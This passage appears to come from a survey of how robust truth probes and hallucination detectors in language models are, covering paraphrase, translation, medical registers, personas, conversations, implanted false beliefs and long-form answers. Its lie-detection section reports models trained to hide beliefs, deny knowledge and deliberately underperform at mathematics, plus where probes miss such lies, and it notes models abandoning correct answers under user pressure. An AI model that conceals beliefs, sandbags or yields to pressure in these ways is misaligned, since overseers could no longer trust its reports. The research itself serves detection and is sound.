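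The slopes are also hard to compare across models and datasets. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation and cannot go below −1. The unit is probably hundredths of AUROC per unit of perplexity. On that scale, a loss of 0.10 in AUROC gives a slope of −1.0 if perplexity rises by 10, but only −0.2 if it rises by 50. Larger models tend to have lower perplexity on all text, so the same loss in AUROC can give them a steeper slope.

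The same problem affects comparisons between topics. The MMLU figures come from 11 of its 57 topics, and three are history exams with very long questions, low perplexity and slopes between −1.80 and −2.04. Electrical engineering starts at about three times the perplexity of US history and has a slope of −0.20. Haller and colleagues were surprised that familiar topics were not more robust, but dividing by a smaller rise in perplexity could produce this pattern.

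A shallow slope can also mean that the classifier never worked. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama out of their size comparison because its AUROC started at just 0.59. The linear probe on Gemma-3-4B has a slope of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00 on all four datasets, which suggests that it was guessing throughout rather than robust.

### Paraphrases instead of noise

Haller and colleagues acknowledge that few users type a stray comma after every fifth character, and say they used noise to make text unfamiliar, not to imitate real use. Paraphrases would be more natural, but it is hard to automatically generate ones that keep the meaning and still differ enough from ordinary text.

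In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) had already tested paraphrases on eight models from the Falcon and Mistral families. They trained a SAPLMA-style network on statements like "Victor Hugo was born in France" and used another model to reword each test statement, without retraining the network. After they removed duplicates and rewordings that changed the meaning, about eight versions of each statement remained. They measured AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 0.5 for guessing when half the statements are true.

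AUPRC hardly changed from one set of paraphrases to the next, but the scores of individual facts often did. The standard deviation across wordings was close to zero for many facts but reached 0.5 for others, roughly what we would get if half the wordings scored 0 and half scored 1. AUPRC stays the same if a different tenth of the facts gets a bad score in each set, but a user who checks a claim in only one wording could still get one of those bad scores.

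Two recent paraphrase tests gave very different results. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on original answers had an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. This was an easy test, because the rewording only added openings such as "To be precise" to the same answer. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested models trained to give wrong answers. A direction with an AUROC above 0.999 on its original data fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions. Replacing a few words lowered the AUROC as much as translating the question into another language and back. If wording were the cause, the larger change should have lowered it more, so something else about the new test set may explain part of the drop.

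Natural rewording can change a model's answers. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) generated paraphrases that made a question-answering model answer incorrectly, and these were only slightly longer and more complex than harmless paraphrases. The paper tested answers rather than probes, but it shows that text can cause errors without looking noisy.

### Translation

In Haller and colleagues' experiments, translating statements barely raised their perplexity but reduced AUROC more than that small rise would predict. A model can evidently assign low perplexity to a French sentence and still separate true statements from false ones less well in French than in English.

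Other evidence on translation is more favourable. Mahaut and colleagues applied their English-trained probes to French and Polish without retraining, and AUPRC was 0.73 to 0.91 in French and 0.61 to 0.91 in Polish. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 1,500 claims in English and seven other languages, comparing a linear probe with the gap between the model's output scores for TRUE and FALSE. Outside English, AUROC averaged 0.910 for the probe and 0.823 for the output gap. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama in Arabic, the probe reached 0.871, while the output gap was close to guessing at 0.523.

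Ahmad and colleagues then corrected the hidden states during processing. At up to three layers, they subtracted the average Arabic hidden state, rotated the result to line up with English and added the English average. This raised the output gap's AUROC in Arabic from 0.523 to 0.841. A shift and a rotation cannot add information about a particular claim, so the model must already have represented much of the truth signal in a direction its output layer did not use.

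This makes it unlikely that translation generally destroys the signal. Haller and colleagues may have found a larger loss because they used different statements and models. Machine translation errors could also have contributed, since a mistranslated statement may no longer match its label.

### Medical questions in four styles

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* tested writing styles that a medical chatbot might encounter. The researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each question-and-answer pair in four styles, producing 4,000 items. The researchers asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was medically correct, and trained linear probes on the textbook-style versions of 400 questions. The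 table shows average results on the other 100.

| Register | Example | Perplexity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | "What is the most frequently encountered etiology of …?" | 8.6 | 0.775 |
| Patient | "My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure" | 13.1 | 0.728 |
| Colloquial | "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" | 51.6 | 0.696 |
| Clinical note | "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" | 62.0 | 0.631 |

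AUROC drops by an average of 0.095 from the textbook register, and it is lower in registers with higher perplexity, as Haller and colleagues would predict. The researchers nevertheless call the probes largely robust, because perplexity rose six- or sevenfold in the two hardest registers. The 0.095 average somewhat understates the drop because it uses the best layer for each register, chosen on the test questions. When the researchers chose the layer from textbook data alone, the drop grew to 0.160.

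Training on all four registers recovered an average of 0.061 on the three non-textbook registers. On clinical notes, a difference-of-means probe beat logistic regression by 0.070, which is consistent with Marks and Tegmark's warning that logistic regression can overfit its training data.

Thresholds transferred much worse than rankings. For Llama-3-8B, the best threshold was 0.64 on textbook questions, 0.97 on patient questions, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on colloquial questions. Some confident errors involved negation. For example, the probe gave a score of 0.000 to a correct answer saying that a drug was not the likely cause of a patient's symptoms.

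Of the output-based scores, P(True) came closest to the probes. It nearly matched them on the two larger models, trailed them by 0.05 and 0.04 on the two Gemma models, and lost only 0.063 when the register changed. The probes beat agreement between repeated answers by 0.06 to 0.11 and token entropy, a measure of uncertainty about each output token, by 0.13 to 0.31.

### Changes of specialty and exam

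The same researchers trained probes on seven medical specialties and tested them on eight others, which lowered AUROC by only 0.031. AUROC fell further on other exams, by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA, with the answers unchanged, made almost no difference (0.559 compared with 0.561). The researchers conclude that the drop on MedMCQA comes from how its items are constructed, most plausibly from its wrong answers.

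Answer length is another possible explanation. Sonnet tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, and a classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten text. On MedQA's original answers, word count was barely better than chance (0.52), and a probe trained and tested on those answers averaged 0.653, well below the 0.775 for rewritten textbook questions.

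The MMLU and MedMCQA tests also used original answers, so changing the exam removed the length cue too. AUROC on the MMLU questions was about 0.65, the same as for the probe on original MedQA answers. The whole 0.12 drop could therefore come from using answers that Sonnet had not rewritten. Measured against the same 0.65, the drop on MedMCQA is about 0.09 instead of 0.21. When Sonnet rewrote the MedMCQA answers as well as the questions, AUROC rose to 0.727.

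The length cue could also make the probes look more robust to style than they are, because it was present in all the rewritten registers. A smaller test without this problem used 84 unedited questions that people had posted on Reddit, each with a correct claim from a physician's reply and a version made wrong by a small edit. Word count did not help distinguish the correct claims from the wrong ones (0.51), yet the textbook-trained probe reached 0.695 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 on Llama-3-8B, but only 0.606 and 0.542 on the two Gemma models. At least for the larger models, part of the signal remains in questions written by real users, but it is too weak to check medical advice safely.

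### Stability as a clue to correctness

How stable a score is under small changes might indicate whether an answer is right. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) built a classifier called CCPS on this idea in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*. It changes the hidden state instead of the text, which avoids generating and checking paraphrases.

For each token t in an answer, CCPS takes the last layer's hidden state h, from which the model predicted t. It finds d, the direction of length 1 in which the probability of t falls fastest, and moves the hidden state along it in five steps:

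h_s = h + ε_s · d, with ε_s = 4, 8, 12, 16, 20

After each step, the output layer computes new token probabilities. CCPS records how uncertain they are, how much they differ from the original ones, and how large a push is needed to make another token the most likely. A small neural network uses these measurements to predict whether the answer is correct.

With only two possible tokens, the size of push needed has a simple formula. Let m be the lead of the chosen token's raw score over the other's, and let w_t and w_v be the weights that the output layer uses to compute the two scores. The push needed to close the gap is

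ε = m / ‖w_t − w_v‖

If the output gap m is 5 and the difference between the two answers' weight vectors has length 0.5, the answer changes at a push of 10, between the second and third steps. That push equals the distance from the hidden state to the boundary between the two answers, so in this simple case the measurement is the output gap rescaled.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested CCPS on four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.83 on multiple-choice MMLU questions and between 0.66 and 0.71 on open-ended versions, where a method that fine-tunes the model to judge its own answers did better on two of the four models. CCPS improved calibration more consistently, making the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy about 55% smaller than with the strongest earlier method.

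CCPS perturbs the model's representations at the last layer, so it tests how stable the model's choice of words is, not whether the model would judge a paraphrase the same way. Like semantic entropy, it can therefore miss confident errors, unless its training examples reveal some other difference between those errors and correct answers.

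## Tests with personas, conversation and lying

Researchers can also keep a claim's wording and change its context, for example by adding a sentence before it, having the user dispute it or telling the model to answer as someone else. If the change doesn't affect whether the claim is true, a probe for statement truth should give the claim the same score. Lying needs separate treatment because a liar's statement differs from what the liar believes.

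### An added premise

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed supporting sentences before answers to school science questions. One question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The prompt can first state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there, and label each statement correct. It then gives December or June as the answer and labels it correct or incorrect. The probes use the hidden state at this last word.

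Schouten and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe for Llama-2-7B on answers without premises. When the prompt described the premises as correct, the probe's output averaged 0.78 for right answers and 0.24 for wrong ones. When the prompt described them as incorrect, the averages were 0.59 and 0.41. The premises therefore affected the probe's output, even though it was trained without any.

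It also responded to irrelevant text. The researchers replaced the premises with unrelated sentences or random characters and measured

error = |score with irrelevant text − score without premises| / |score with real premises − score without premises|

If real premises raise a score from 0.50 to 0.70 and random characters lower it to 0.35, the error is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. For this probe, the average error was 1.04 with random characters and 0.90 with unrelated sentences, so irrelevant text moved the scores about as far as real evidence did. Training on prompts with premises lowered the errors to 0.52 and 0.58. The measure ignores the direction of shifts, so the error can be high even when irrelevant text raises some scores and lowers others, leaving their average unchanged.

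When a prompt calls a true premise incorrect, a model can reasonably either accept the prompt's claim and assign a lower probability to the answer the premise supports, or rely on what it learned in training and leave that probability unchanged. After instruction tuning, probe scores in the later layers of OLMo-7B depended more on what the prompt asserted than they had before. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

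Moving the premises' hidden states in Llama-2-13B towards "false" along the probe's direction lowered the scores of answers that followed from the premises by at most about ten percentage points. The direction therefore had some influence on how the model represented later sentences.

### When the conversation changes the probe's verdict

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on yes–no science questions, using Gemma 3 27B's hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". They first tested it with a simple prompt that told the model today is opposite day and gave two reversed examples. The probe then ranked false answers above true ones. It may have learned which answer an assistant should give, which is normally the true one.

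To remove this ambiguity, they added opposite-day prompts to the training data, with labels that still followed the facts. The new probe handled general science questions well throughout longer conversations, but its ranking reversed on questions about the topic under discussion. In a conversation about machine consciousness, it eventually scored the claim that the model has conscious experiences above the denial. The ranking also reversed in a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. This second case is better evidence, because the question of whether the model is conscious has no settled answer.

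For both conversations, the researchers replayed existing transcripts as if Gemma had written them. A conversation with Gemma's own replies gave similar results. A science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested ordinary disagreement instead of role-play. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 TriviaQA questions and then received one follow-up message. The table shows how many answers changed.

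| User's second message | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer is correct | 2 | 8 |
| Says the answer is wrong, with no alternative | 12 | 71 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states a wrong one | 0 | 30 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states the right one | 65 | 15 |

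A bare objection made many right answers wrong but corrected few errors. Most corrections came when the user supplied the right answer.

Tran trained a logistic regression probe to predict whether first-turn answers were correct, then applied it to the second-turn answers without retraining. The probe used the last layer's hidden states, averaged over the answer's tokens. The next table gives AUROC on held-out questions before and after the user objected and proposed a wrong answer.

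| Score | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| Average token probability | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.564 | 0.729 |

P(True) initially performed as well as the probe, and its performance did not decline. When the model gave up a right answer for a wrong one, P(True) fell by an average of 0.85, so the model was giving an answer that it rated as very unlikely to be true when asked directly. The frozen probe failed to detect much of this difference. A developer monitoring conversations should therefore compare the probe with P(True) both on first answers and after the user objects.

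Tran argues that the probe in Qwen2.5-7B gives a higher score to whichever answer the model keeps. When the model repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again, the probe's score rose by an average of 0.32 on held-out questions. In Llama-3-8B, it rose by 0.20. The score did not reliably rise in the four other models tested this way, and in some it fell.

On the questions used for training, however, the score of repeated errors rose in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. Regression to the mean probably explains much of this. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe separated its own training examples perfectly, so wrong answers started with very low scores and almost any change in the hidden states would raise them. Probes trained on shuffled labels often produced an equally large rise in several of the models where the held-out result failed, which is consistent with this explanation. Tests of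 a frozen probe should therefore use new questions as well as a new turn of conversation.

### Speaking as a scholar of 1500

A persona can lead a model to assert falsehoods without any argument for them. In the November 2026 forum post *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh told Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models called 41% to 89% of falsehoods from that period true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth probes also shifted towards "true" on these statements.

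The shift could cause the answers or merely accompany them. Ghosh tested this by removing the truth directions from the models' internal representations. If the persona worked through those directions, the answers should have returned to normal, but the persona's effect shrank by only 0% to 13%. For example, if a persona raised the share of falsehoods called true from 5% to 65%, reducing its effect by 13% would still leave the share at about 57%.

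The output of a probe at the position where the model gives its answer correlated with that answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe's direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. A probe can evidently predict an answer very well from a signal that does little to produce it. Ghosh is confident that the answers changed but less confident about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The same information may also exist in directions that the removal left intact.

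*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found much smaller changes in probe scores. The study used 15 historical personas, including Darwin, and rescaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on 300 answers written in character raised the score of falsehoods the persona would have believed by only 0.05, to 0.43. These falsehoods must have scored about 0.38 before fine-tuning, well above the false-statement average of 0, perhaps because many older texts assert them.

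Personas had a clearer effect on the relative scores of falsehoods. Falsehoods the character would have accepted kept higher scores than similar ones the character would have rejected, for all 15 personas and under both prompting and fine-tuning. A probe's ranking of falsehoods can follow a persona even when its scores for period beliefs barely rise, which may explain part of the difference from Ghosh's result.

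Sturgeon and colleagues compared role-play with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in many other situations. They also tested open character training, a more intensive way to train a persona. They challenged each model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." to see how firmly it held to false claims.

| Training of Llama-3.3-70B | Rise in probe score | False claims defended |
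|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

The rise of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, whereas the other two rises are for period beliefs, so the subject matter may explain some of the difference. The middle row is harder to reconcile with using probe scores as a measure of belief, because open character training produced the most stubborn defence of false claims but less than half the probe shift of emergent misalignment.

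Fine-tuning can also change the direction a probe needs. The truth directions before and after emergent misalignment had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 (an angle of roughly 55 degrees), so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. Personas may cause similar problems for probes that detect other properties. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) found that models represent traits such as assertiveness differently depending on the persona, and that probes for those traits also vary in how well they work.

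### Facts implanted by training

A model playing a role may still treat the real facts as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model treat false claims as true. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 40,000 synthetic news articles, textbook passages and other documents that supported a false claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For comparison, they wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the most effective one.

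They then trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 general-knowledge items and applied it to the false claim and the fact it replaced. With both methods, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the fact as false. The main exceptions were false claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

When challenged, however, models trained on documents mostly defended the claim through a four-turn debate, while prompted models often abandoned it. The ordinary probe classified the claim similarly in both cases, so it could not distinguish a lasting change from one that disappears when the model is challenged.

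The success of prompting here also contrasts with the small effect of personas in Sturgeon and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that a persona prompt describes a character, while these prompts were written to make a particular claim convincing. The statement's position in the chat does not seem to explain the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their scoring with the placement used here.

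Slocum and colleagues next asked whether any linear probe could separate implanted falsehoods from real facts. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama-3.1-8B and added 20 topics they had not edited. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59. Without the true implanted claims, a probe could succeed by detecting synthetic training material.

These stricter probes identified most of the falsehoods, including many that the ordinary probe had missed. They failed on every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended, and on three of the five about plausible earlier events. But a probe's ability to identify false claims does not show that the model disbelieves them. The researchers found that one of these probes relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how ordinary a text is. The synthetic documents also contained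 more words expressing surprise than normal web pages, which may have affected the model's representations in ways unrelated to truth.

### Why a lie detector needs verified beliefs

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a false statement that the model makes while believing it is false. Unlike the MASK benchmark (Ren et al.), it does not require an intent to mislead.

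A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may still represent the sky as blue, may now represent it as green, or may have learned to produce the sentence without any relevant belief. The model is lying only in the first case, so a detector that doesn't flag the sentence misses a lie in that case and is right in the other two. A detector that does flag it may be detecting a side effect of fine-tuning rather than a lie. Researchers therefore can't tell whether the detector succeeded unless they have checked what the model believes.

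Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of open models that others had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were meant to conceal. One earlier model, trained to treat the user as female, treated the user as male in 23% of cases on new tasks.

They therefore trained 13 models of their own, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before replying. The models cover seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing academic citations or deliberately doing badly at mathematics. One model treats the user as a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it uses feminine word endings and attributes them to the user's gender in its reasoning, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked about it directly.

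The researchers kept only replies whose reasoning clearly contained the hidden belief. Because they had trained the reasoning too, it might not reflect what determines the reply. They therefore tested the models on new tasks where the belief would matter. Among the models with a secret about the user's gender, Qwen 3.5 acted on it in 60% of these tasks and Qwen 3.6 in 78%. On 94% of new problems, the models that hid their mathematical ability reasoned about underperforming.

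This verification is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Showing that a model believes the opposite of its reply is already a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that someone can detect by other means. A model whose reasoning also concealed its belief would be left out, although it might be the most important kind to catch.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors, fitting the three trainable ones separately to each model.

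| Detector | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | Another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the reasoning and the reply and rates how likely a lie is |
| Apollo probe | Hidden states averaged over the reply, with a classifier trained on facts written under honest and deceptive instructions |
| Did-You-Lie probe | The hidden state at the model's yes or no when asked whether it just lied |
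| Unrelated-questions classifier | The gaps between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated follow-up questions |

The first test used prompted lies from 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. Some of the labels may be wrong, because a role-play instruction could lead a model to represent the false answer as true. The expectation-inverted statements that Ying and colleagues used in their transfer tests have the same ambiguity.

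On the 13 trained models, every detector based on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse. The table gives the median results, along with results on prompted lies from the same underlying models for comparison.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
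| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to guessing, but its AUROC was as high as the Did-You-Lie probe's, which suggests that its threshold was misplaced. If the scores of lies and honest replies are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The Did-You-Lie probe came close, at 0.65. The researchers had set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies. Choosing a better threshold would require labelled lies from the trained model, which an auditor would rarely have.

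The same probe's earlier results also depended on its threshold. The 2025 study that introduced the probe reported that it detected at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest replies. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73%.

The researchers also prompted the original models, without fine-tuning, to keep the same secret about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were again close to chance, so they fail on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models, so fine-tuning is the more likely cause of its decline. None of these models had been trained under pressure to evade a probe, and such pressure can weaken probes.

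The chain-of-thought judge did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because it could read the model's reasoning, and the researchers had selected replies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. They think it more plausible that a weak signal, such as the Did-You-Lie probe's, could help auditors who also have other evidence.

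## Tests on free-form and long generated text

Most of the classifiers so far scored a single statement or a short answer. A chatbot's biography of someone may run to several paragraphs, in which most claims may be right and a few wrong. Readers can't identify the wrong claims from one score for the whole answer, so a useful classifier has to score parts of the text, and its training data needs a label for each part.

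### From a paragraph to labelled tokens

Suppose a model writes this paragraph:

"Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband and Henri Becquerel. Eight years later she won a second one, in medicine."

Fact-checking pipelines such as FActScore and SAFE rewrite a text as short claims, search for evidence on each one and classify it by whether the evidence supports it.

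| Claim | Words in the paragraph | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | "Warsaw" | True |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | "1867" | True |
| Marie Curie won a share of the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | "the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics" | True |
| The other winners were Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel | "her husband and Henri Becquerel" | True |
| Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1911 | "Eight years later", "a second one" | True |
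| The second prize was in medicine | "medicine" | False |

Whether the fifth claim is true depends on the sentence before it. If the model had dated the first prize to 1905, "Eight years later" would mean 1913, and the same words would be false. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) raises this objection to methods that score sentences one at a time.

The year 1911 also appears nowhere in the paragraph, so part of the rewritten claim has no tokens for a probe to use. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) therefore labels spans of the original text. In that paragraph, the tokens of "medicine" get the label 1 and all others get 0. A probe trained on such labels can score each token as the model writes it. The pipelines are much slower, because one sentence can contain tens of claims and checking each one takes several searches and model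 calls.

Span labels work best for invented names, dates and citations. "Medicine" fits less well because the category exists and is wrong only for this prize. If the model had written that Becquerel won the second prize, every name would be real, and an annotator would have to decide which words to mark.

### Plausible falsehoods and the model's own answers

Probes trained on template sentences may not work on what models actually write. A model would hardly ever produce some of Azaria and Mitchell's false sentences, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, first repeated the original SAPLMA experiments with 100 newly trained classifiers. Their average accuracy at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B was 82.8%, almost the same as the original 83.0%. They then built two harder datasets.

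The first keeps the templates but uses false values that are likely under the model. For each true sentence, the researchers substituted every other value in the table and measured the perplexity of each result. They kept a fact only if the true sentence was among the 10% of candidates with the lowest perplexity, which they took as a sign that the model had learned it. The false version's perplexity had to be less than 10% above the true sentence's.

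For the second dataset, they asked the model each TriviaQA question ten times and had GPT-4o mini judge the answers. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. The table shows accuracy at the best layer, and its first two rows cover the same five topics.

| Test data | Llama 2 7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original template sentences | 83.2% | 71.9% |
| Template sentences with plausible false values | 74.5% | 64.8% |
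| The model's own answers to TriviaQA questions | 59.4% | 58.3% |

The first drop varies a lot by topic. On Llama 2, accuracy fell only from 92% to 89% for cities, but from 79% to 58% for animals. The new animal set has 116 sentences, so the 58% figure is imprecise. Still, absurd sentences like the one about the zebra probably made the original animal set too easy.

Training on templates doesn't explain the second drop, because the classifiers in the last row trained on the model's own answers. Fitting a new threshold did not help. Still, 59% probably understates how well a probe would do on ordinary answers. Every question in the set has both correct and incorrect answers, so a probe cannot do better by recognising hard questions. Choosing questions this way also favours those on which the model is unsure. The dataset pairs each answer with a label but leaves out the question, so some answers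 may be ambiguous.

Results from other tests on free-form text vary widely. In the PARALLAX audit, for instance, the same probe scored 0.91 on HaluBench and 0.47 on RAGTruth.

### Invented entities in long answers

Obeso and colleagues collected much more training data. They started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts for detailed factual answers, and wrote about ten times as many new ones on general topics, famous people, scholarly citations and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the entities in each answer, searched the web and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information to judge. Entities with either of the last two labels counted as hallucinated.

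Their linear probe scores each token at a layer 95% of the way through the model. The score of an entity is the highest score among its tokens. Training has to allow for spans that are longer than the actual error. In "born in 2002", for example, the only wrong token may be the final "02". The researchers therefore minimised

(1 − ω) · (sum of token losses) + ω · (sum of losses on each entity's highest score)

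and raised ω from 0 to 1 during training. At first, every token in a wrong entity should score high. By the end, one high-scoring token is enough, while every token in a correct entity should still score low.

They also trained a version with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights in the layers before the probe. These adapters change the model itself and can alter what it writes. When training penalized such alterations, the Llama-3.1-8B version kept an AUROC of 0.89, and a judge preferred its answers to the original model's 52.8% of the time, so quality did not noticeably suffer.

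The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. HealthBench consists of medical prompts and MATH of mathematics problems, and neither was in the training data.

| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.647 | 0.842 | 0.793 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.948 | 0.864 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.983 | 0.875 |

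At a false-alarm rate of 10%, semantic entropy detected 39% of the hallucinated entities in LongFact answers, the linear probe 65% and the probe with adapters 72%. The probes' lead is largest on long text, and on short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy scored higher (0.938) than the linear probe (0.918). In 2025, *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* also found that output probability and entropy were not enough to separate factual from false content in long text. One likely reason is that a long answer offers many ways to continue a sentence, so a token can be improbable without being wrong.

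The MATH result suggests that the probe detects more than invented names, but solution length may explain part of the result. The researchers scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, and a longer solution has more chances to contain a high score. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, their length alone would raise the AUROC.

In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han and colleagues (2025) trained lightweight probes on hidden states to score the factuality of claims in long answers. They used open models with up to 405 billion parameters. The probes needed only one answer and did about as well as methods that sample many, with up to 100 times less computation.

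### Noisy labels and a ceiling on the score

Claude's labels are far from perfect. A human annotator agreed with them on 42 of 50 entities (84%). In a larger check, Obeso and colleagues inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

These rates would limit the score of even a perfect detector. Suppose 500 of 1,000 entities are wrong and Claude's mistakes are random. Claude flags 403 of the wrong entities and 79 of the right ones. A perfect detector would flag 403 of the 482 entities Claude flagged (84%) and 97 of the 518 it didn't (19%). Its AUROC against Claude's labels would be (0.84 + 0.81)/2, or about 0.82, and changing the share of wrong entities doesn't raise this figure noticeably.

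The classifiers scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on long text, which is above that ceiling. Perhaps Claude labels real answers more accurately than doctored Wikipedia passages. Otherwise, the classifiers must have learned to reproduce some of Claude's mistakes. For example, the pipeline may count obscure but real people as hallucinated because a web search finds too little about them. Checking against human labels on a larger sample would show which explanation is right.

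### Transfer between short and long text

Labels for short answers take much less work to produce, so Obeso and colleagues tested whether a probe could learn from those alone. They trained linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on either short or long answers. On TriviaQA, probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on short ones. On LongFact, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones, regardless of the number of short training examples.

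The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the data. A TriviaQA answer has one labelled entity in a predictable place, whereas a long answer mixes names, dates and citations with ordinary words, and the probe must give low scores to all the correct ones. Probes therefore transfer better from long answers to short ones than from short to long.

Classifiers transferred better between models. A classifier attached to one model and run on another model's text usually came within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of its score on its own model's text. Classifiers on larger models did better on every test set, and all classifiers did worse on text written by larger models. This suggests that the classifiers depend heavily on the reading model's knowledge of the subject, rather than on a trace of the writing model's uncertainty.

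In a practical test, the researchers stopped Llama-3.3-70B whenever a token's score crossed a threshold and replaced the answer with "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the model normally attempted about 80% of questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but thresholds low enough to reduce errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

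### Errors in long chains of reasoning

*Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) found that unsupported claims can become more frequent as an answer gets longer, even when the model's judgement of what it knows hardly changes. In a chain of reasoning, later steps build on earlier ones, so one mistake can invalidate many later sentences that look correct.

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a step label to record whether the current sentence introduces an error, and a prefix label to record whether the reasoning up to that point depends on one.

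| Step | Step label | Prefix label |
|---|---|---|
| The train travels for 2.5 hours at 60 km/h | Sound | Sound |
| So it covers 160 km | Error | Error |
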